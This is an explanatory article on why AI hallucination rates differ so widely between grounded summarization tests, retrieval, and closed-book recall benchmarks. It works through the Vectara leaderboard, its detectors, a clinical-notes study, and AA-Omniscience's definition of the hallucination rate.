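# Why hallucination rates differ between grounded and closed-book tests

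## What a hallucination figure measures with and without a source

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that the language model o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported a rate of 2.4% for o3 on the same test when the model could search the web.

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts that writing well. Traces of the facts in the writing stay behind in those numbers, so the finished model can answer many questions with no document in front of it. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge, or simply the model's memory. In the loosest sense of the word, a model hallucinates when it writes something fluent and plausible that the evidence does not bear out.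 A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that a study counts as hallucinated, and studies differ both in what they let the model see and in what they check its output against. (A system card, the kind of document both o3 figures come from, is the report a laboratory publishes on a model's tests and safety.)

### Memory, context and the four settings

Language models are unreliable when they answer questions about rare facts from memory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A birthday cannot be inferred from anything else in the training text, so a model that has not retained it cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The paper uses this to derive a lower bound: after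 the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that occur exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound holds even when the training text contains no mistakes.

Models often answer even when they don't know the answer, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"), so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks (standard test sets) they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. With a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the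 penalty is nine points, and a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

A model can also take facts from its context, which is all the text it can see when it answers: the question, the instructions and any documents that come with them. The setting of a test is what the model has to work from. Four settings matter for reading hallucination figures:

- *Closed-book:* the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents and no tools.
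- *Grounded:* the tester supplies a source text and the model must keep to it. Summarizing a news article is a typical task.
- *Retrieval:* a search step fetches passages and puts them in front of the model before it answers. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- *Browsing:* the model has a tool with which it searches and reads the web itself while answering, so it can try a second query when the first turns up nothing.

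*When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), an essay on search tools for academics, divides retrieval into two steps, finding passages and then summarizing them to answer a question. The second step is close to the grounded setting. Errors can occur when the search returns passages that lack the answer or when the model misreads passages that contain it.

The test setting determines what the model can see, but researchers choose separately what the grader checks the answer against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how this choice can change the verdict. In its example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the text,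 while one who studies question answering might not, because the reply is true. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source wins when two conflict. In summarization, the document counts as the truth and the model sees all of it, whereas in a closed-book test the real world counts as the truth and the model sees none of it while answering.

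### Faithfulness and factuality

The two researchers in the Holmes example are measuring different things. An output is faithful if the source text supports it and factual if it is true in the world, so it can be one without the other. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) took this distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). Ji, Lee and colleagues also warned that some researchers use "factual" to mean agreement with the source, which erases the distinction.

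An invented article of two sentences is enough to pull them apart:

> Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Mount Everest on 29 May 1935. They stayed at the top for about fifteen minutes.

The year is a misprint for 1953. The rest is true. A model that summarizes the article might write any of the following.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The article supports it | "Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest." Passes both tests. | "They reached the summit in 1935." Passes a faithfulness test, fails a factuality test. |
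| The article does not support it | "Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China." Fails a faithfulness test, passes a factuality test. | "Hillary was an Australian." Fails both tests. |

A faithfulness test counts the claims in the bottom row as hallucinations, while a factuality test counts those in the right-hand column. A grader checking faithfulness therefore marks the true sentence about the border as a hallucination and accepts the false date. A model that corrected the misprint to 1953 without saying so would lower its faithfulness score and raise its factuality score.

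Researchers also divide the bottom row into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "1953" does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the border or Hillary's nationality. Ji and colleagues stress that extrinsic hallucinations are not always errors. Liu and colleagues propose an even more lenient definition, in which a claim that nobody can evaluate against the chosen truth counts as "unknown" and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination.

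Summaries often contain true statements that their source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles, three annotators to each summary. Among the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, 76.9% contained hallucinated material. Each of these "summaries" was the introductory sentence that ran above the article, and it often included a true detail that the article did not repeat. The best of the four automatic systems did slightly better, at 73.1%. But when annotators checked its unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google, the ones they found to be factual made up only 7.8% of its total output. The study presumed the journalists' summaries to be factual and did not check them. Faithfulness scores alone could not have distinguished the journalists from a system that was mostly wrong. Those systems are long obsolete,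 but faithfulness scores still have this limitation.

Later models show it too. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, labelled hallucinations in summaries by ten models as unwanted, questionable or benign, where benign means unsupported by the passage but acceptable to a reader because world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up. Counting only unwanted ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth. Counting all three kinds, the rate was 84% and the rank seventh. (These rates run high because the study picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

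Claims that are false but supported by the source get less attention, partly because some researchers assume they don't occur. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, assume their news articles are correct, so no summary can be both faithful and false. That assumption is reasonable for a curated set of news stories but much less safe for pages that a search tool pulls from the open web.

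The same study shows how hard it is to apply both standards at once. Qi and colleagues took correct summaries and added either a true description ("a city of the United ​Kingdom", after Belfast) or a false one ("a city in America"). They then asked judge models, models that decide whether another model's output is hallucinated, to distinguish summaries with true additions, summaries with false additions, and summaries with no additions. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect and random choice gave 0.32. Letting it look up evidence raised the score only to 0.50.

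Even "supported" is imprecise. Maynez and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, but people and systems infer different amounts. *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* reports giving Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, a text stating that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and asking whether he was born after 2 January 1959. NotebookLM would not draw the obvious conclusion that he was not, but GPT-4o did. Human experts also disagree. In *FaithBench*, agreement between annotators was 0.75 on the clear labels (1 would be perfect) and fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

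The right measure depends on who will check the output. The essay argues that academics should prefer faithfulness, even to a source that is wrong, because a reader can follow the citation and find the mistake there. Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, welcome background knowledge in a summary if it is correct and improves the summary. They concede that the field has no consensus on this.

### How one word came to cover both

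"Hallucination" was first used in computer vision, as a positive term for programs filling in missing detail in an image. In language research, according to Liu and colleagues, work on machine translation used it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support. In both fields, the model worked from a source text. Researchers kept the term when models became good enough to answer questions from memory, without a source text. Ji and colleagues write that in work on question answering, the "source" is world knowledge. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues defined hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, without reference to a source.

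*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate hallucination from factuality. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its context. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had held the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. The paper also redefines "extrinsic" hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. These definitions are hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

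The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) both still sort hallucinations into a factuality type and a faithfulness type. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summarization. Most tested faithfulness by checking the output against the input. Only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge, and in eleven the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked against.

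### A rough model of the gap

Some simple arithmetic illustrates how one model can produce both 33% and 2.4%. It is an illustration only. Suppose a test asks short factual questions and a grader checks each answer against the world. Let k be the share of questions whose answers the model knows, and g the share of the unknown ones that it answers anyway. If all those guesses are wrong, the closed-book hallucination rate, with every question in the denominator, is roughly

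(1 − k)g

With k = 0.6 and g = 0.8, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%. These values of k and g are close to what o3's closed-book result implies, since OpenAI scored 59% of the answers as accurate and 33% as hallucinated.

Even without a search tool, the rate mixes ignorance with willingness to guess. A model with k = 0.3 and g = 0.1 knows half as much as the model in the earlier example but hallucinates on only 7% of the questions. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In the earlier example, the model answers wrongly on 32% of all questions, 35% of the questions it attempted, and 80% of the questions it did not know.

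Now add retrieval. Let s be the share of questions for which the search finds the answer, and m the rate at which the model misreads an answer that is in front of it. Where the search fails, the model falls back on memory. The rate becomes roughly

sm + (1 − s)(1 − k)g

With s = 0.97 and m = 0.015, misreading contributes 0.97 × 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. Guessing contributes 0.03 × 0.32, or about 1.0 point. The total is 2.4%. The model's memory and its tendency to guess are unchanged, but it relies on memory for only 3% of the questions instead of all of them.

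The system cards give neither s nor m, and these two values are only one pair that reproduces the total. A search that always succeeds, with m = 0.024, also gives 2.4%, as does perfect reading (m = 0) with s = 0.925. The published rate therefore cannot show whether the remaining errors come from the search or from the reading. It does imply that, with k and g as above, the search found at least 92.5% of the answers, because otherwise even perfect reading would leave the rate above 2.4%. On a collection where s is only 0.7, the same model would hallucinate on 10.7% of the questions.

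Under this formula, retrieval lowers the rate only if m is smaller than (1 − k)g, meaning the model misreads less often than it would have hallucinated from memory. The model above easily meets this condition, with a misreading rate of 1.5% and a closed-book rate of 32%. But if a model knows 95% of the answers and guesses on a fifth of the rest, its closed-book rate is 1%, and the same retrieval system would raise it to about 1.5%.

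The arithmetic leaves out several things that matter in practice. It uses the same k for every question, but a person too obscure for the model to recall is probably also hard to find by search. If k is 0.2 among the failed searches, guessing contributes 1.9 points instead of 1.0. The arithmetic also assumes that the retrieved text is true and that the model answers from it, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to resolve a conflict between the text and its memory even after perfect retrieval. Finally, it holds g fixed, though g may change when text is supplied, even text that lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues add that a test with no credit for abstention still rewards guesses when the search fails.

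The formula does not apply to summarization, which is graded on faithfulness to the source. The whole article is in the context, so no search can fail, and the closest equivalent to a closed-book guess is a detail the model adds from memory. A faithfulness grader counts that detail as an error even when it is true, so a model that remembers more can score worse. A summary also makes many claims where a short answer makes one, and a single bad claim is often enough for the whole summary to count as hallucinated. If each of 20 claims independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the summary has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one error.

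## Summaries of a supplied article: the Vectara leaderboard

Since 2023 the software company Vectara has run a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing an article, meaning that the summary is unfaithful to the article. In August 2025 Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed a rate of 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.8% for o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI model set to reason at length before answering. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported 15.85% and 12.52% for the same two models. Most of the paper's authors work or have worked at Vectara. Both tests are grounded, so the gap of more than tenfold must come from differences in the texts, the tasks and the judge.

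### From article to percentage

The procedure on the current board, which Vectara launched in late 2025, has three steps.

1. Vectara sends the model one article with a fixed prompt. The prompt restricts the model to the passage: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." It also limits the summary to 20% of the article's length and gives the model a set sentence with which to decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient.
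2. Vectara runs the article and the summary through HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), a detector it trained for this purpose. HHEM returns a score between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model actually summarized.

The cut-off at 0.5 turns a graded score into a yes or no. A summary that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.02, and a small error in a job title can count as much as an invented death. The rate therefore measures how often summaries are flagged, not how serious their errors are.

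Vectara excludes refusals when it calculates the hallucination rate, so it also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarized. The two figures should be read together because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining hard articles. For example, a model with a hallucination rate of 5% and an answer rate of 95% summarizes 95 out of 100 articles and hallucinates in about five of them. If it would also have hallucinated in all five it declined, its rate on the full set would be 9.75%, nearly double the published one. Vectara acknowledges this loophole, and its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any with an answer rate below 95%.

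The old leaderboard handled refusals differently. It gave every model the same 1,000 documents, then computed all the rates on the 831 that every model had summarized. Most of the other 169 had triggered some provider's content filter, although none contained illicit material. Scoring every model on the same documents made the comparison cleaner, but it meant dropping a document if even one model failed to summarize it.

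### Why memory matters so little

A model can summarize a news story about people and events it has never encountered, and the prompt restricts it to the information in the article. Its knowledge from training should therefore matter little.

The old board's results support this. Qwen3-0.6B, with only 0.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), hallucinated in 3.7% of its summaries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among the strongest models of 2025, did so in 4.8%, and OpenAI's o3 in 6.8%. Nobody would expect Qwen3-0.6B to beat either of them on a general-knowledge quiz. GLM-4-9B-Chat, another small model, scored 1.3%, close to the 1.4% of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

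Vectara gives two good practical reasons for testing against a source. Outsiders don't know what text a model was trained on, so they generally can't tell which of its answers are made up. And a detector that could judge any claim without a reference text would need at least as much knowledge as the models being tested. Vectara also calls the summarization rate a good analogue for how truthful models are overall, but that is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-0.6B ranking above o3.

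Vectara also offers the rate as a guide to accuracy in retrieval systems. That is more plausible, but only for the step where the model reads the retrieved text, because the leaderboard supplies the article and doesn't test retrieval.

### Errors that the score cannot register

Like any faithfulness check, HHEM passes a summary that repeats a mistake in its source, such as the misprinted Everest date. A larger weakness is that it checks only whether the article supports what the summary contains, so a summary can pass while leaving out the main point. A summary of a drug trial could leave out the side effects and still score perfectly. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model that copied out the article would also technically avoid hallucinating. The 20% limit in the new prompt rules out copying the whole text, but a model could still copy a few safe sentences. The hallucination rate doesn't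 measure how useful a summary is, so a cautious, vague summarizer has an advantage over one that tries to connect the parts of a complicated argument.

### Longer and harder articles

The documents on the old leaderboard were short. Tamber and colleagues put the median at about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer. They came from sources such as the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. By August 2025, about 30 models had rates of 2% or less. On 831 documents, GPT-4o's 1.5% amounts to about 12 flagged summaries and o3-mini-high's 0.8% to about seven. Sampling error alone gives a 1.5% rate a margin of roughly 0.8 percentage points either way, so chance could explain much of the order among the top models.

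Vectara cited this clustering as a reason for building a new set of articles. The new set has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words), and covers ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sports. Vectara classed 3,792 of the articles as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. Its example of a low-complexity text is a magazine-style piece about panic attacks. Its high-complexity example comes from a processor's reference manual and explains which pins determine the order in which the device tries its boot modes, with frequent references to tables elsewhere in the manual.

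Rates went up, and by very different amounts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeded 10%. For several other models the old board offers a comparison:

| Model | Old board, August 2025 | New board, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
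| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (later version: 7.7%) | over 10% |

GPT-5 at high reasoning hallucinated half as often as Flash-Lite on short articles but at least three times as often on the new set, if the reasoning setting was similar. The old table was therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for long technical documents. These are launch figures for 2025 models, and Vectara adds new models as they appear.

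Within the new set, Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones. When it divided the articles into ten groups by length, the rates generally rose with length. Vectara interprets both patterns as signs that these articles are harder to summarize, which is surely part of the explanation. In the processor manual, for example, a summarizer has to keep several ranges of pin numbers apart, and swapping two of them makes the summary wrong.

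But some of the length effect may arise because Vectara counts failed summaries, not failed claims. The prompt lets a summary grow with its article, and more claims mean more chances to fail. Suppose a model makes one claim every 15 words, and each claim has a 0.5% risk of failing, as in the earlier example, regardless of the article's length. A 45-word summary of a 225-word article then contains three claims and fails about 1.5% of the time. A 600-word summary of a 3,000-word article contains 40 claims and fails 18% of the time. Vectara's rates therefore cannot distinguish a model that makes more errors per claim on long articles from one that only writes longer summaries of them.

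It is unclear why the strong reasoning models did so badly, and Vectara notes the pattern without explaining it. A model trained to work through problems may draw conclusions the article does not state, which the prompt forbids and the detector penalizes. But the older results don't show that reasoning always raises the hallucination rate. On the old board, GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with its thinking mode on (4.5%) as with it off (4.4%). In the test by Tamber and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of the twelve models they list.

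### The detector makes mistakes too

Every figure on the leaderboard depends on HHEM. It is fast enough, and needs little enough computation, to check thousands of summaries. Its open version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than the models it grades. Tamber and colleagues measured HHEM's agreement with human annotators using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of clean summaries it passes, so random guessing gives 50%. When judging whole summaries, the open version averaged 65.8% over four sets of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o, the best of the much larger models they tried as judges, reached 77.4%.

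HHEM's errors could make a low published rate an underestimate. HHEM flagged 1.5% of GPT-4o's summaries, so false alarms could affect at most 1.5% of them, and its mistakes on those articles must be mostly misses. With almost no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 65.8% means that HHEM catches about 32% of the hallucinated summaries. If HHEM performed like that on the leaderboard, a published rate of 1.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 4.7%. This is at best an indication of scale, because the four test sets contain different texts and older models, and Vectara says it ranks models with a stronger commercial version of HHEM.

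*FaithBench*, a human-labelled set, allows a more direct check because its passages come from the old leaderboard. Bao and colleagues looked for articles on which five automatic detectors, including HHEM, disagreed about at least seven of the ten models' summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts of the summaries. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, so even experts overlook hallucinations on a first reading.

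After removing garbled texts, the team had 66 passages with ten summaries each. The annotators found unwanted hallucinations, the kind that world knowledge does not excuse, in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries. That was the lowest rate of the ten models. It comes to about 26 summaries out of 66, against about 12 that HHEM flagged in the whole set of 831. So even if every other GPT-4o summary on the board were flawless, 26 bad ones in 1,000 documents would already make 2.6%. (The two counts are almost a year apart, and Vectara may have used different versions of GPT-4o.)

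No detector did well on these passages. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, while HHEM's commercial version scored 55.7% and its open version 51.4%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Bao and colleagues had picked passages on which detectors disagreed, so low scores were likely, and they warn against applying the numbers to ordinary articles. Still, when the ten models were ranked only by the annotators' "unwanted" label, their order on *FaithBench* was fairly close to their order on the leaderboard. HHEM seems better at telling good summarizers from bad ones than at measuring their hallucination rates.

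Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. It sells HHEM as a service, along with a tool that corrects hallucinations, and offers both to readers at the end of its announcement of the new board. It also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth on the old board with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, as measured by Vectara's own detector. The articles in the new set are private, which stops developers from training their models on the test but also stops outsiders from repeating it. In Vectara's favor, its own researchers published the evidence of HHEM's weaknesses, and the old board's summaries are public, so anyone can recheck them.

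### The same models with another judge and other tasks

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a judge model, to improve on HHEM. Before judging a new summary, it receives other models' summaries of the same article. Human annotators have labeled these summaries and marked the words they objected to and the relevant part of the source. Models often make mistakes on the same sentence of a source, so the earlier mistakes help the judge find new ones.

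To test the method, the team hid the labels of one *FaithBench* summary at a time and gave the judge the nine others. With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier method on the same summaries. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that annotators had labelled unwanted and passed 176 of the 203 they considered clean. Those figures exclude the disputed "benign" and "questionable" summaries. When these were counted as hallucinated, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%. FaithJudge works only on articles that people have already annotated, so running it on Vectara's 7,731 new ones would take a great deal of labor.

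The leaderboard built on FaithJudge adds two tasks to summarization. Both come from RAGTruth, an existing collection of model responses with human labels. In one, the model answers a question from supplied passages. In the other, which researchers call data-to-text, it writes an overview of a business from a structured record of the kind a review site keeps, with fields for opening hours, parking and so on. The breakdown shows how much lies behind an overall figure:

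| Test | Items | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old leaderboard, scored by HHEM | 831 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| FaithJudge: *FaithBench* summaries | 72 | 40% | 35% |
| FaithJudge: RAGTruth summaries | 150 | 10% | 8% |
| FaithJudge: questions on supplied passages | 139 | 5% | 6% |
| FaithJudge: data-to-text | 150 | 20% | 12% |
| FaithJudge: all four together | 511 | 15.85% | 12.52% |

The overall rate pools all 511 responses, so it depends on how many come from each task. GPT-4o's 15.85% would be 18.8% if the four tasks had equal weight, and 5% if the test contained only questions. The models' rates differ most on data-to-text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, hallucinated in 51% of its business overviews and 12% of its answers to questions.

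Part of the difference from the old leaderboard is by design. The *FaithBench* articles are ones that confused hallucination detectors. Tamber and colleagues also removed every RAGTruth source on which none of that collection's six models had hallucinated. They count invalid responses, such as failures to produce a meaningful summary, as hallucinations too. These choices raise the rate, so 15.85% is no better than 1.5% as an estimate of how often GPT-4o hallucinates when summarizing an average article.

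The judge's share of the gap is easier to isolate, because the team had three judge models grade the same responses. For o3-mini-high's 511 responses, the judge built on o3-mini-high itself counted 64 hallucinations (12.5%), the one built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 (5.7%), and the one built on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick counted 94 (18.4%). The rankings varied much less than the rates. All three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models they graded, and they disagreed only on the order of the other two, with Gemini 2.0 Flash rating its own responses slightly below o3-mini-high's.

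Rankings also depend on the judge. Tamber and colleagues compared how *FaithBench*'s human annotators, FaithJudge and the old HHEM leaderboard ranked the same ten models, counting all kinds of hallucination. FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order in six of the 45 pairs of models, and the HHEM leaderboard reversed it in 16.

### Clinical notes checked sentence by sentence

People can also do all the judging. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. The task resembles Vectara's, with a conversation in place of an article. The team ran 25 transcripts from PriMock, a public set of mock consultations, through 18 versions of its prompts and workflow, which produced 450 notes.

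Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if they found no evidence for it. Then they marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. Errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment counted as major. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

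Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated. The doctors rated 84 of them as major. Pure fabrications were the most common type (82), followed by negations (56). Major errors occurred most often in the treatment plan section, where a wrong instruction could do the most harm.

The 1.47% figure looks like those at the top of Vectara's old board, but it is a percentage of sentences, and the notes averaged 29 sentences each. If hallucinations were spread randomly across sentences, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. If each of the 191 hallucinations were in a different note, the share would be 42%. Clustering in the same notes would lower the share. Counting every note with at least one hallucination, as Vectara does with summaries, could therefore have turned the same 1.47% into a rate of a third or more.

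In a second pass, the doctors counted omissions, which the leaderboard does not measure. They marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences as omitted, or 3.45%. This percentage uses yet another denominator, which makes the rate look low because it includes greetings and asides that no note should contain. Counts per note are easier to compare. On average, a note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. The doctors considered 17% of the omissions major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations, but there were so many more omissions that the major ones outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore have missed most of the errors that mattered to patients.

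Results also varied widely between the 18 versions. With one prompt, the 25 notes contained nine hallucinated sentences, four of them major. A revised prompt spelled out the style and told the model to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. This cut major hallucinations to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another version had the model first break the transcript into a list of short facts and write the note from that list. It produced 54 hallucinated sentences, more than a quarter of all those in the study, and 47 major omissions. Because the model wrote the note from the list instead of the transcript, anything it lost or distorted in the list could carry over into the note.

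Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The model's notes appear to have a similar number of omissions and fewer errors, although "error" in that estimate covers more than unsupported text. Like Vectara, the team had an interest in the result, since they list Tortus AI, a London company, as their affiliation and tested notes from their own system. Their rate is also at the bottom of the published range, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives as 1.47% to 61.6%.

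## Answers from memory: the AA-Omniscience benchmark

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of factual recall. A grader compares the model's short answers with reference answers, so the test measures factuality, whereas Vectara's measures faithfulness. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, launched it in November 2025 and released version 1.1 in October 2026. On version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of about 70%. The two figures total more than 100% because they have different denominators.

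### The questions and the four grades

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the original set of 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience* by having OpenAI's GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has one short, exact answer, such as a name or a number. The software then rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020. The team wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

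The prompt tells the model to give only the answer. It adds that a model that doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, should make this clear, because that is better than a wrong answer. A judge model then assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, the grades work like this:

- *Correct:* "24.8".
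- *Partially correct:* "25", which is accurate but not precise enough.
- *Incorrect:* "28.0".
- *Not attempted:* a reply that the model isn't certain of the value.

The grading is strict in places. In one example given to the judge, the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library and the reply is "1.5". The judge is told to mark this incorrect, so it counts as a hallucination. The grading is more lenient on hedged answers. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them right, the answer is marked "not attempted".

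### Correct answers are not in the denominator

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, among those it failed to answer correctly. In the rough model of the gap given earlier, this rate corresponds to g, the willingness to guess, and not to (1 − k)g, the share of all questions answered wrongly.

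Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so 68 − 46 = 22% of the answers were incorrect, and the remaining 10% were partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it is 22 / (22 + 10), or about 69%, though rounding in the published figures could move it by about four points either way. Reading this rate as a share of all answers would overstate the number of incorrect ones about threefold.

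The same calculation works for models on the original version of the test. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. The final column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model, version 1 | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
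| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave false answers to the same share of questions as Fable 5, yet its hallucination rate was less than half of Fable 5's. Haiku had far more questions it couldn't answer, and it declined most of them. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. The last column is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to believe an answer a model has given, and Haiku does worst of the five models on it.

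Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more, even if it makes no more mistakes. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate becomes 10/20, or 50%, although it still gives 10 wrong answers. Similarly, between Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%, while false answers fell from about 31 to 24 in every 100 questions.

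(The Fable figures describe a combination of models. Anthropic routes requests that its safety system flags to an older Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions, including some in AA-Omniscience.)

### Low rates through abstention

Closed-book hallucination rates can be low. On version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Its net score is outside the top three, and the third-highest score is 46, so its accuracy is at most about 48%. It must therefore have declined or only partially answered at least about half of the questions. It answered between 2% and 4% of all questions falsely.

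A year earlier, Google's models behaved very differently. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led version 1 with a score of 13, and its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's 39%. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of about 85%. It led because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, though it guessed at most of the others instead of declining to answer.

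A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. On an earlier edition of the board, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. Declining questions at random also lowers the rate. If Fable 5.1 had declined a random half of the questions on version 1.1, it would have had 34% right, 11% wrong and 55% declined or partially correct. Its hallucination rate would have dropped from 69% to 17%, even though it would have been no better at judging what it knows.

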